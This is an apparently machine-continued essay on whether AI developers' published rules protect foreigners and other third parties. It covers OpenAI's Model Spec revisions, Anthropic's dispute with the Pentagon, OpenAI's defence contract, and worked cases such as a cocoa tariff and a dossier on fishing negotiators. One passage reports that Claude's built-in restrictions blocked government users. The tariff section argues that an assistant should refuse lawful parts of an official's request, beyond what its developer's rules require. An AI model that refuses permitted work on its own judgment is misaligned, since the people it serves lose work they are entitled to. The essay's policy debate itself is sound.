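On paper, OpenAI's protections against the harms it lists apply regardless of nationality. The company bases them on human safety and human rights, and its models should refuse to help a government persecute a minority, whether at home or abroad. Its surveillance rule likewise isn't limited to any one country's citizens.

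The red lines appear in the Spec's overview, before the direct instructions to the model, and they guide OpenAI's policies as well as its models' behaviour. The company could therefore keep its commitment on manipulation by enforcing its usage policy against the contractor.

Of the three invented cases, the covert posts most clearly cross the red lines. It is a little unclear whether "targeted or scaled" applies to manipulation or only to exclusion, but several hundred posts aimed at one country's voters would qualify under either reading. It makes no difference that the contractor is from another country.

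The red lines mostly don't cover the profile of the fishing negotiators. Collecting facts about five people is not mass surveillance. The privacy commitment covers people who interact with an AI system, and the five delegates are only discussed in someone else's conversation. If the employee meant to use the delegates' debts to frighten them, the ban on manipulation might apply, but the employee can leave that purpose out of the request.

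The tariff is further from anything on the list. OpenAI introduces the grave harms with "such as", so the list isn't complete, but everything on it involves violence, weapons, abuse or repression. Forced labour is the closest to an economic harm. A tariff that put thousands of families out of work could cause more suffering than some of the acts OpenAI forbids without resembling any of them.

The root-level concern with breaking the law is also hard to apply between countries, because OpenAI's description of that level doesn't specify whose law. For example, breaking into a foreign ministry's computers may be legal in the intruder's country but a crime where the computers are, and a tariff can be legal at home but still breach a treaty.

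National law affects assistants more directly through localisation, the adaptation of a product to a particular country. OpenAI promises that localisation in its consumer products will never override any principle above guideline level, unless the law requires it. A state might use this exception to change what its residents read, for example by requiring chatbots to give the official account of a border dispute. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant adaptations, including those it makes because of local laws, and especially when they could affect fundamental human rights. This disclosure would warn readers about the official account but wouldn't correct it. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require operators to follow these additional principles.

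### What changed in October 2026?

The version of 29 October 2026 appears to offer outsiders more. OpenAI explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's summary, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The new value of care includes attention to the people affected. Because the losses from the cocoa tariff are foreseeable, someone arguing that GPT, as the new text calls the model, should consider the growers could cite both provisions.

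However, the structure around those values has barely changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged. If attention to those affected is a default, the trade ministry can tell its tool to disregard the growers, unless their losses count as harm that the firm limits protect against. Nothing in the red lines suggests that they do.

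One revision may weaken outsiders' position. According to Mowshowitz, the old Spec had a root-level section on controlling side effects, and the new one makes this a user-level principle, which an explicit instruction can override. The March essay describes the guidance as avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises, and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. For example, an agent booking cargo space for an exporter shouldn't cancel other firms' bookings to make room. Mowshowitz reports the opinion of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that the change makes no functional difference given what users could already do, but he regrets it anyway. Neither version would have helped the growers much, because the official asked for the cost to fall on foreign suppliers, which makes their loss part of the task rather than a side effect.

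Mowshowitz reports that the new description of root-level rules puts less emphasis on physical harm and on protecting the chain of command, and more on exposing private personal information and violating applicable laws. He thinks this is a bad change overall, but it may help the five delegates in the fishing negotiations, since their debts and marriages are more likely to count as private information than their speeches are. Whether it does depends largely on what "exposing" means, because an assistant that compiles facts already scattered across court records and newspapers reveals nothing new but makes those facts much easier to use against someone.

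The new text also bars GPT from getting around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. A model that isn't allowed to write the covert posts therefore shouldn't ask another agent to write them.

The new Spec also includes OpenAI's March argument about autonomy. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides" what somebody really wants or what future society should choose. GPT may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should warn people who are being foolish but not stop them.

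This guidance gives the assistant a reason to tell the official about the growers' losses, in case the official has overlooked them. But the test is what the official would want after thinking it over. If the official already knows that villages abroad will lose most of their income and still wants the duty, the guidance gives GPT no further reason to hold back. Warning a user and then complying makes sense mainly when the user is the one who would be harmed by a bad decision.

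Mowshowitz lists "love humanity" among the things OpenAI removed from the Spec, along with kindness and curiosity, though he also writes that it was "not entirely removed". OpenAI presented the cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style, and he would have given it more authority. This change may matter least, even though it sounds the most relevant to humanity's interests, because by his account the section was user-level and an explicit instruction could already override it. The trade ministry could have told its tool to consider only the national interest under the old Spec too. Removing the section still changes what a model learns to care about without such an instruction, and most users will never give one.

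Constantin also reports that GPT can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If taking a side means arguing for the one the user picks, both countries in a border dispute can have an equally good advocate. If it means giving the model's own verdict, a bias from training could favour one country in millions of conversations, and users who asked for an honest opinion would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

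Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. A more helpful example here would be a legitimate government making a lawful request that would severely harm people abroad. The example answer could show whether GPT should mention the harm once, suggest a milder schedule or refuse part of the work. Without such an example, two people could read the new passages on care and on faithfulness to intent and reasonably expect opposite answers.

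Even a clear example wouldn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something inconsistent with the Spec, and because it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. For example, if its training examples about harm to others mostly involve people near the user, it might not extend the lesson to growers in another country. OpenAI published a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, with the March essay to find such gaps, and Constantin reports that the company is now trying new training methods to teach the five values.

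### Rules and character

This account of Claude's constitution relies on Mowshowitz's comparison of it with OpenAI's Model Spec, not on Anthropic's text. He says the Model Spec sets out principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October 2026 revision, if anything, widened the difference.

OpenAI accepts part of the case for character. It compares its approach to a written constitution together with case law, because general principles can't cover every case in advance and need rulings to interpret them. It also doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters. As systems act more independently, it expects trust to depend more on dispositions, such as how well they communicate uncertainty and reason about human values in context.

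Relying on a model's character can protect people outside the conversation in cases nobody wrote a rule for. A decent person drafting the cocoa schedule would probably notice how it affects the growers, even if the job description never mentioned them. But outsiders can't easily check how such a model will treat them. Anyone can read a published ban on mass surveillance and complain when a model breaks it. If a developer promises only that its model will use good judgment, the growers can't tell whether the model weighed their losses and found them smaller than the benefits or never considered them.

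Emphasising character also leaves open whether an assistant should favour one nation. Many people consider patriotism a virtue, while others admire someone who treats a stranger's suffering as seriously as a neighbour's. Miller and Nussbaum could both want an assistant of good character and still disagree about the tariff. A developer that relies on character therefore still has to explain how a good character treats foreigners, just as one that relies on rules has to decide which losses to foreigners the rules cover.

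### Where the Model Spec is silent

Neither the red lines nor the authority levels mention nationality. The red lines therefore protect outsiders too, since a ban on persecution with no exceptions covers people everywhere. The authority levels treat users equally whatever their country, so a desk officer in the cocoa exporter's ministry has the same authority over the model as one in the importer's. But the growers have no authority over it in either country, and the authority levels don't otherwise protect them from losses that no prohibition covers.

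The table compares the two versions of the Model Spec. It leaves out Claude's constitution because a general contrast between rules and character isn't detailed enough to fill in its entries. It also omits documents from Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, China's rules on generative AI, and the rulebook that Constantin says Microsoft published in September 2026. A document's absence from the table is not evidence that it doesn't address the question.

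| Question | October 2025 version | 29 October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count? | OpenAI's, then the operator's, then the user's | The same order |
| Whose interests count? | The model serves operators and users; OpenAI aims to prevent serious harm to "users or others" | The model serves human intent, with attention to foreseeable consequences and the people affected |
| Do the rules mention nationality? | Silent in the red lines and authority levels | Silent in the red lines, which are unchanged |
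| What can an operator change? | Defaults at developer level and below, including objectivity | Most rules, within firm limits |
| Can a user waive the control of side effects? | No, it is a root-level rule | Yes, by explicit instruction |

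## What changes when the customer is a government?

A ministry that signs up for a commercial model on the same terms as a business has to accept the published rules. Defence and intelligence agencies can often negotiate. The AI company may waive part of its usage policy for them, train a separate model for them, or sign a contract that specifies how they can use the model and who checks that use.

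These arrangements affect people abroad in different ways. If the agency has only a waiver, the model may still refuse a harmful task because its training hasn't changed, but a specially trained model might not. A contract can restrain the agency, but normally only the agency and the company can enforce it, and the foreigners it affects will probably never read it.

### What agencies may do that other customers may not

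In 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. Those terms would still have barred the contractor's request for several hundred fake posts, even if the client were an intelligence agency.

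The permission for foreign intelligence analysis covers more than the examples given. Early warning of an invasion helps people on both sides of a border, but an agency could also use that label for a study of a friendly country's bargaining position.

By February 2026 Anthropic was doing much more for the US government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, lists operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses and says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. He names only two uses that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included: mass domestic surveillance, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The 2024 list of bans was longer, and he doesn't explain which of the other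 bans still applied to the military.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Those two exclusions led to a public fight. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being free to use AI models for any lawful purpose. According to Amodei, it threatened to drop Anthropic as a supplier and to designate the company a "supply chain risk". It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the department would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it. He refused to give way on 26 February.

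President Trump then used social media to tell all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and said that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

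Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on all but one of its claims, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. She ruled that this was unconstitutional retaliation for speech. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

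The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Anthropic lost 2-1 on 25 September. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supports more regulation of AI.

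The majority also found ample support for the department's worry that Claude might not work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. Amodei had written in February that Anthropic never raised objections to particular operations. Both accounts can be true if the argument was about what the contract meant, but that distinction might not matter to a commander waiting for an answer.

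On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complains that the panel let the department act without any prior process and despite straightforward evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The petition was still undecided on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

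A win might come too late to matter much. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. A refusal meant to protect someone does little good if the customer can get the same service elsewhere. In this case, though, the replacement supplier also claimed to have limits on surveillance and weapons.

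### Can a model's values be a security risk?

The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority decided that the law requires no bad motive. As CCIA explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow, so only the company's conduct matters.

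Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

The majority's reasoning could easily extend to concern for foreigners, though neither opinion is about that. If a developer trained its model to take civilian losses abroad seriously and to decline some military planning because of them, the product would have a built-in restriction that sometimes stopped it from doing what an officer asked. Under the majority's reasoning, the developer's reasons for adding that restriction would not help its case.

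The government does have a reasonable worry. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are so large and opaque that the department can't evaluate them as it would physical hardware. An officer planning an evacuation needs to know in advance whether the model will finish the job. Both the officer and an outsider trying to check the model's conduct are better served by a published rule than by a general disposition to weigh everyone's interests. A developer that wants to protect outsiders from its military customers therefore has a strong reason to do so through a few explicit limits.

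But the worry doesn't justify everything the department did. Amodei accepted that the department could choose other contractors, and he offered to help with a smooth handover. The designation went further and restricted what other suppliers could use in their work for the department.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the contract it reached on 27 February. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, within stated limits. OpenAI also rules out three uses for this work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

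The first version drew heavy criticism, and OpenAI announced stricter wording on 2 March. The table compares the amended agreement with the position Anthropic took in February.

| | Anthropic's stated position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Refuses mass domestic surveillance | Bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Foreign intelligence | Supports lawful missions | Allows it under existing law; agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
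| Autonomous weapons | Refuses fully autonomous ones while models are unreliable | Bars models from directing them independently where law or policy requires human control |
| Checks on use | Contract terms and restrictions built into the model | Contract terms, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safety systems and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It has a point about enforcement. The models run in the cloud, where OpenAI can operate and update its own filters, so it doesn't have to rely on the department's account of how people use them. OpenAI also says it isn't supplying models with the guardrails off.

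The wording on weapons is weaker because it depends on rules that the department partly writes for itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text does date the directive on testing autonomous weapons, to January 2023. But it forbids independent direction of such weapons wherever "Department policy" requires human control, without giving a date for that policy. In June the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, so the missing date could matter in practice.

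Critics have concentrated on the surveillance clause. Tech Policy Press asks how a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance treats information about Americans that turns up incidentally in a large dataset. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that American governments have previously stretched legality to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, had answered that the department hadn't asked for help with bulk data on Americans and that the agreement didn't permit it. TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language left legitimate questions open.

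The amendment addressed some of this by covering personal data that the government buys from commercial sources, but it covers only Americans' data. If the department buys the phone locations of everyone in a foreign city, this clause doesn't stop it from analysing them with OpenAI's models.

### Whose privacy do these limits protect?

In American surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is roughly a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation. The OpenAI clause therefore protects a Kenyan engineer with a green card in Texas but not her sister in Nairobi, even if the department holds the same records about both. Anthropic's refusal of *domestic* surveillance has a similar limit, since Amodei also supports lawful foreign intelligence.

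The red line against mass surveillance in OpenAI's Model Spec isn't limited to Americans. OpenAI says the safety systems it runs for the department include its three red lines and other principles, so this broader commitment may still affect what the models do. Even then, foreigners would depend on OpenAI to enforce it, while Americans also have a clause in the contract.

Amodei argues that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a comprehensive picture of "any person's life". AI can do the same to people abroad, such as the sister in Nairobi, so anyone who defends a boundary between domestic and foreign surveillance needs another reason why it is worse for a state to surveil its own people.

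One reason is that the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the American government, and an American company can hardly help that government evade it. This explains why Americans have a legal claim, but it doesn't mean that foreigners have no moral claim.

Democratic accountability is a better reason. A government that can watch all its citizens can find out who is organising against it and intimidate them before the next election. That would remove the main check on everything else the government does, including its conduct abroad. Foreign intelligence agencies usually can't arrest the people they watch, and what they learn sometimes prevents wars. Goodin's view that each state is responsible for protecting its own people supports the same conclusion, because the Kenyan government is supposed to look after the sister.

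But foreigners can't vote a foreign government out, and they rarely have a usable remedy in its courts. Goodin's argument also depends on their own state being able to protect them, and the Kenyan government, for example, can't audit a classified American system. A state has power over people beyond its borders if it can bomb them, refuse them visas or pass their files to the police in their own country. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones" lose most from such deals, partly because secrecy makes it hard to find out what military AI does in war.

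A rule that lets a government use AI to watch everyone except its own people looks worse when every country adopts it. Each person would then be protected from only one of the world's roughly 190 governments. Two allies could even watch each other's citizens and swap the results.

The democratic argument justifies a stricter rule at home, but it doesn't justify having no limit abroad. A developer could let an agency use its AI to investigate a particular foreign arms dealer but not to monitor a whole foreign population. Neither company's defence terms make this distinction.

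The limit on autonomous weapons protects foreigners more effectively, although neither company presents it that way. Most people near an American weapon's target are likely to be foreigners, and a more reliable weapon is less likely to hit the wrong people. Amodei defends the limit on the grounds that current models are too unreliable and would put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He adds that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, so this protection could end once the technology improves.

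### Who should decide what is lawful?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, describes an unbroken chain of accountability from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. AI companies are outside that chain. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of a system that soldiers depend on, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

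Even Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei writes that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Voters can't remove an AI company's board as they can a president, and it would be alarming if a chief executive could switch off an army's planning tools because he disliked a war. The disagreement is over whether a company may decline in advance to sell its product for certain lawful purposes. Most suppliers can refuse such sales without taking control of anything.

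In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former national security officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum separately. Nguyen thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress draws the line on lawful use. He prefers Congress, because legislation could turn a disputed ban on domestic surveillance into a legal guarantee. Horowitz supports human accountability through the chain of command but says it works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

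Giving the decision to Congress would help Americans most. Foreigners have no vote there either, and the memorandum's accountability section refers to the privacy of "American citizens". An elected government has a good claim to decide on behalf of its voters, but a much weaker claim to decide how much harm people elsewhere must put up with. A vendor has no mandate from those people either. Still, it needs less authority to refuse than the government needs to go ahead, because its refusal leaves the government free to act by other means.

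OpenAI's agreement may also conflict with the memorandum. The company says it keeps full discretion over its safety systems and can update the filters that enforce its red lines. A filter that blocks an analyst's request could count as a commercial entity preventing the use of a system. The two texts are compatible only if the government has approved the filters, in which case OpenAI has less independence than its announcement suggests.

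The memorandum also bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech or "embed ideological bias". It defines eleven terms, but ideological bias is not one of them. An official could reasonably use the rule against a model that inserted political opinions into intelligence reports, but could also use it against a model that mentioned civilian deaths abroad more often than a commander would like. Leaving out those deaths would also favour one side, so the rule needs a definition of bias before anyone can use it to distinguish a neutral model from a patriotic one.

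None of this applies directly to a trade department drafting a cocoa tariff, unless the department also has a national security role. It also isn't a model for every country. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Cutting off users by country

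Companies also decide which countries' users to serve. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military companies. He also supports strong export controls on chips.

A ban on a military supplier is easy to defend, since the supplier could use Claude against other people. A ban based on links to a ruling party can reach much further, because many ordinary businesses in a one-party state have some link to the party. Amodei's statement doesn't specify how close the link has to be. Users at a shipping firm or a food processor could lose help that their foreign competitors get, which would clearly depart from equal service, whatever the security case for the ban.

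Governments can force a company to restrict access by nationality. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models at the time. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had switched both off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time. Constantin reports that Indian developers lost the models overnight. Americans lost them too, but Mythos 5 came back first for a group of US organisations.

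The order restricted access by citizenship rather than location, so it covered a French programmer in Ohio but not an American one in Paris. The government's stated concern was cybersecurity safeguards, which is legitimate because a model that helps people break into computers endangers everyone. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Under the original order, an American criminal would have kept access, while a hospital in Mumbai defending its network would have lost it.

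When the controls ended about two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He may have meant only the safeguards, but taken literally, his remark describes a different goal from alignment under the four-party account.

### How the companies reconcile this with their missions

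OpenAI says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. In a 2024 announcement, Anthropic spoke of helping the world make the transition to transformative AI safely. But OpenAI also wants "the people defending the United States to have the best tools", and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to help the United States and other democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries.

Both companies answer that the two aims are compatible. OpenAI says it believes strongly in democracy, that potential adversaries are increasingly building AI into their systems, and that a good future requires AI companies to work closely with the democratic process. Amodei treats a democratic lead in AI as worth protecting even if Anthropic loses revenue. Like Nussbaum's defence of special care for one's own sphere, their argument depends on such favouritism being good for people in general.

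Whether helping a government also benefits humanity depends on the request. If American forces use Claude to detect preparations for an invasion and the warning deters it, the country under threat benefits more than the United States does. Many people living under the hostile government benefit too, since they would have had to fight. The benefit to humanity is harder to see if an agency uses the model to monitor a friendly country's population in bulk. The companies' general statements support both uses equally, so they can't replace a judgment about each kind of work.

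The argument is also a reason to favour democracies, not Americans as such. If the companies took it literally, they would offer comparable terms to any democratic government and protect the privacy of people in other democracies as carefully as that of US persons. OpenAI's published contract wording doesn't do this, and in its statement, Anthropic asks only for a limit on domestic surveillance. A preference for democracies also doesn't help when two of them disagree. If the country that taxes processed cocoa and the country that exports it both hold free elections, the case for defending democracy gives an assistant no reason to take either side.

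## How should it handle economic and intelligence requests?

Since the assistant favors neither country, it has to look at what each one is asking it to do. The cocoa tariff and the profile of the fishing delegates are useful cases because almost anyone would help with the basic version of either, but a series of small changes can turn it into work that almost nobody should do.

### What the assistant needs to find out

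The assistant should first ask who would be harmed and whether they could avoid it. It should then consider whether the method is open or depends on someone not knowing about it, and whether it is legal, though two countries may have different laws. It should also roughly estimate how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it later.

The assistant may not know who is asking. A student and a trade official can send the same message about cocoa duties, so in practice the assistant is choosing a reply for everyone who might plausibly send it.

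Some of these questions matter more than others. Severity can settle a case alone, so an assistant can refuse to help starve a town without looking up trade law. Legality is rarely enough to decide a case, because much of what governments do to foreigners is legal at home, contested abroad, or both.

### The tariff, step by step

Keeping cocoa processing at home is ordinary industrial policy. The official's other aim, making foreign suppliers absorb as much of the duty as possible, needs a closer look because of how an economist would carry it out.

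Buyers at home normally bear part of an import duty through higher prices, and sellers abroad bear the rest through lower prices. For a small duty, the sellers' share is roughly *d*/(*d* + *s*). Here *d* is the percentage by which the importing country cuts its purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which foreign sellers cut their shipments when the price they receive falls by 1%. If *d* is 1.5, sellers who can easily find other customers might have an *s* of 6 and bear 1.5/7.5, or 20%, of the duty. Sellers with almost no other customers might have an *s* of 0.5 and bear 1.5/2, or 75%.

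The official has little control over how shoppers respond to prices, so the practical way to raise the foreign share is to tax the goods whose makers have the fewest other buyers. Taken literally, the official's request is for the assistant to find the suppliers least able to sell elsewhere. Taxing them would be very close to the one-sided trade that Miller thinks governments must not force on foreigners.

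The duty may not even work. The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers paid nearly all the cost of their country's 2018 tariffs, although few countries have more buying power. The official might learn from an honest study that the duty would mostly make chocolate more expensive at home.

The losses abroad are also uneven. Factory workers in the exporting country would lose first. Growers would lose too, because local factories had been competing for their beans, but some might lose little because raw beans stay exempt. The assistant can look up how much of the country's income comes from cocoa, but it can't easily find out whether the importing government plans to offer aid or how many growers have savings.

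The method is open, but the exporter has less legal protection than one might expect. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep each product's duty within an agreed ceiling and, with some exceptions, to charge every member the same rate. A duty on processed cocoa can comply with both rules and still fall mostly on one country, because few others sell the product. The exporter can bring a case if it thinks the duty breaks the rules, but an importer that loses can stall by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. Even a final victory usually gives the exporter only the right to retaliate with its own tariffs, which have little effect if it is a small country.

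A later government could repeal the duty in a week, but it couldn't as easily reopen a factory that had sold its machines or restore the education of a child who had left school to work.

In this case, the assistant should draft duties that protect home processing and tell the official who abroad would lose from them. It should also offer a gentler version, perhaps one that phases the duty in or exempts the poorest suppliers. It has good reason to decline to search for captive suppliers, at least when they live in a poor country that exports little else. Declining would go beyond OpenAI's published rules, under which the model would probably do the whole task. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* are more relevant because they support government uses of AI that serve "public benefit, not merely state power". But a tariff that helps home processors arguably serves the public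 benefit of the importing country, and the phrase doesn't specify whether the public includes the growers.

Declining would protect the growers only a little, since the formula is in textbooks and the official could apply it in a spreadsheet. Declining would matter more if an assistant were running the whole analysis across thousands of products, because few ministries have the staff to do that by hand.

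### From a tariff to a food shortage

If the official had asked only for a study of how a duty would affect prices and jobs in both countries, the assistant should help. The exporting country's ministry needs the same figures to prepare a response, so a policy of refusing such studies would hurt the growers too.

Suppose the official wants to threaten the exporter with the duty unless it gives up a fishing ground. Governments often threaten tariffs in trade negotiations, and a country that can walk away has little reason to complain. This exporter can't walk away, so the official would be using its dependence on cocoa to take something unrelated.

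International law's principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another on matters that each state may decide for itself, but it covers less economic pressure than it seems to. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that American economic measures, including a trade embargo and a deep cut in sugar imports, did not breach the customary principle, although the embargo did violate a treaty between the two countries. A threatened duty on cocoa would be much milder, so the exporting country would probably need a treaty to challenge it, and an assistant whose only limit was legality would write the threat.

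Suppose the official then asks for a plan to cut the exporting country off from imported rice, so that hunger forces its government to give in. The assistant should refuse without needing to know more about the official, because the plan would cause severe harm, including deaths, among people who had no part in the dispute.

The law settles less here than most people would assume. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime, but in peacetime a government can often decline to sell its own grain, and WTO rules allow temporary limits on food exports to relieve a critical shortage at home. Those rules do not excuse creating a shortage abroad. A deliberate campaign to deprive a population of food could amount to a crime against humanity, but a court would probably not rule on that until long after the harvest had failed.

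OpenAI's published rules are clearer. Besides its red lines, the October 2025 Model Spec has a root-level rule against giving detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people or property. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model may give neutral facts but should leave out instructions and strategic insights that would make harm easier.

That distinction matters because relief agencies ask similar questions. An agency might want to know which countries would run short of food if a port closed, so that it can store grain nearby. A sanctions official might want to know whether a proposed measure would cause hunger, so that they can exempt food. When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions under its binding powers, every member state must apply them. States disagree about how far one country may impose sanctions alone. Both kinds commonly include humanitarian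 exemptions, which the assistant can help design. If the user then asks how to get around those exemptions, the intent to cause harm is fairly clear.

Sanctions can also limit whom the assistant serves. An American company may have to refuse a user in a sanctioned country, even if the question is harmless.

The table compares the three moral positions with the October 2025 Model Spec.

| Request | Serve any lawful aim | Weigh everyone's interests equally | Serve the user within limits | OpenAI's 2025 rules |
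|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the effects of a duty | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Make foreign suppliers bear the most | Help | Probably refuse | Draft the duty, state the cost, don't seek out captive suppliers | Help; no rule covers the loss |
| Threaten the duty to gain a fishing ground | Help, unless a treaty forbids it | Probably refuse | Refuse if the exporter can't afford to say no | Silent |
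| Cause a food shortage | Depends on the law | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

### The fishing delegates, step by step

A foreign ministry preparing for talks normally researches the other side's delegates. Their speeches, careers and past concessions are public, and the delegates expect the ministry to know about them. The research does them little harm, so an assistant should help with it fully, and do the same for the other delegation.

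Questions about a minister's temper are slightly different. Summarizing how the minister has behaved in televised debates is fair comment on public conduct, but a psychological diagnosis based on the same clips would be guesswork, and the employee might act on it as if it were fact.

The debts and marriages need more care, because some facts about them have a proper use. A delegate whose husband owns a trawler fleet has a conflict of interest that bears directly on the quota, and many countries make politicians declare such things. But the other side has no good use for knowing that her marriage is failing. Similarly, a delegate's seat on the board of an insolvent fishing company may be relevant, while her personal credit card debt isn't.

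Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available online. For public figures, the model may give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, the assistant gives the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one. This rule protects the five delegates better than the red lines do. It would probably stop the model from revealing the credit card debt, but it need not stop it from reporting a declared interest in a trawler company. The rule is harder to apply to a delegation that includes a well-known minister and a little-known fisheries scientist, since only the minister is clearly a public figure.

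Private medical data is an easier case. Knowing that a delegate is having cancer treatment would let the other side schedule exhausting late sessions. Once the information is out, she can't make it secret again. The assistant can refuse to look for it without knowing the employee's motive.

The answer may change if the employee already has the file. OpenAI allows limited requests to summarise, translate or classify material that the user supplies, even if the model couldn't have produced that material otherwise. The model should assume that the user has the right to share it. OpenAI reasons that somebody who already has a text gains little from a summary of it.

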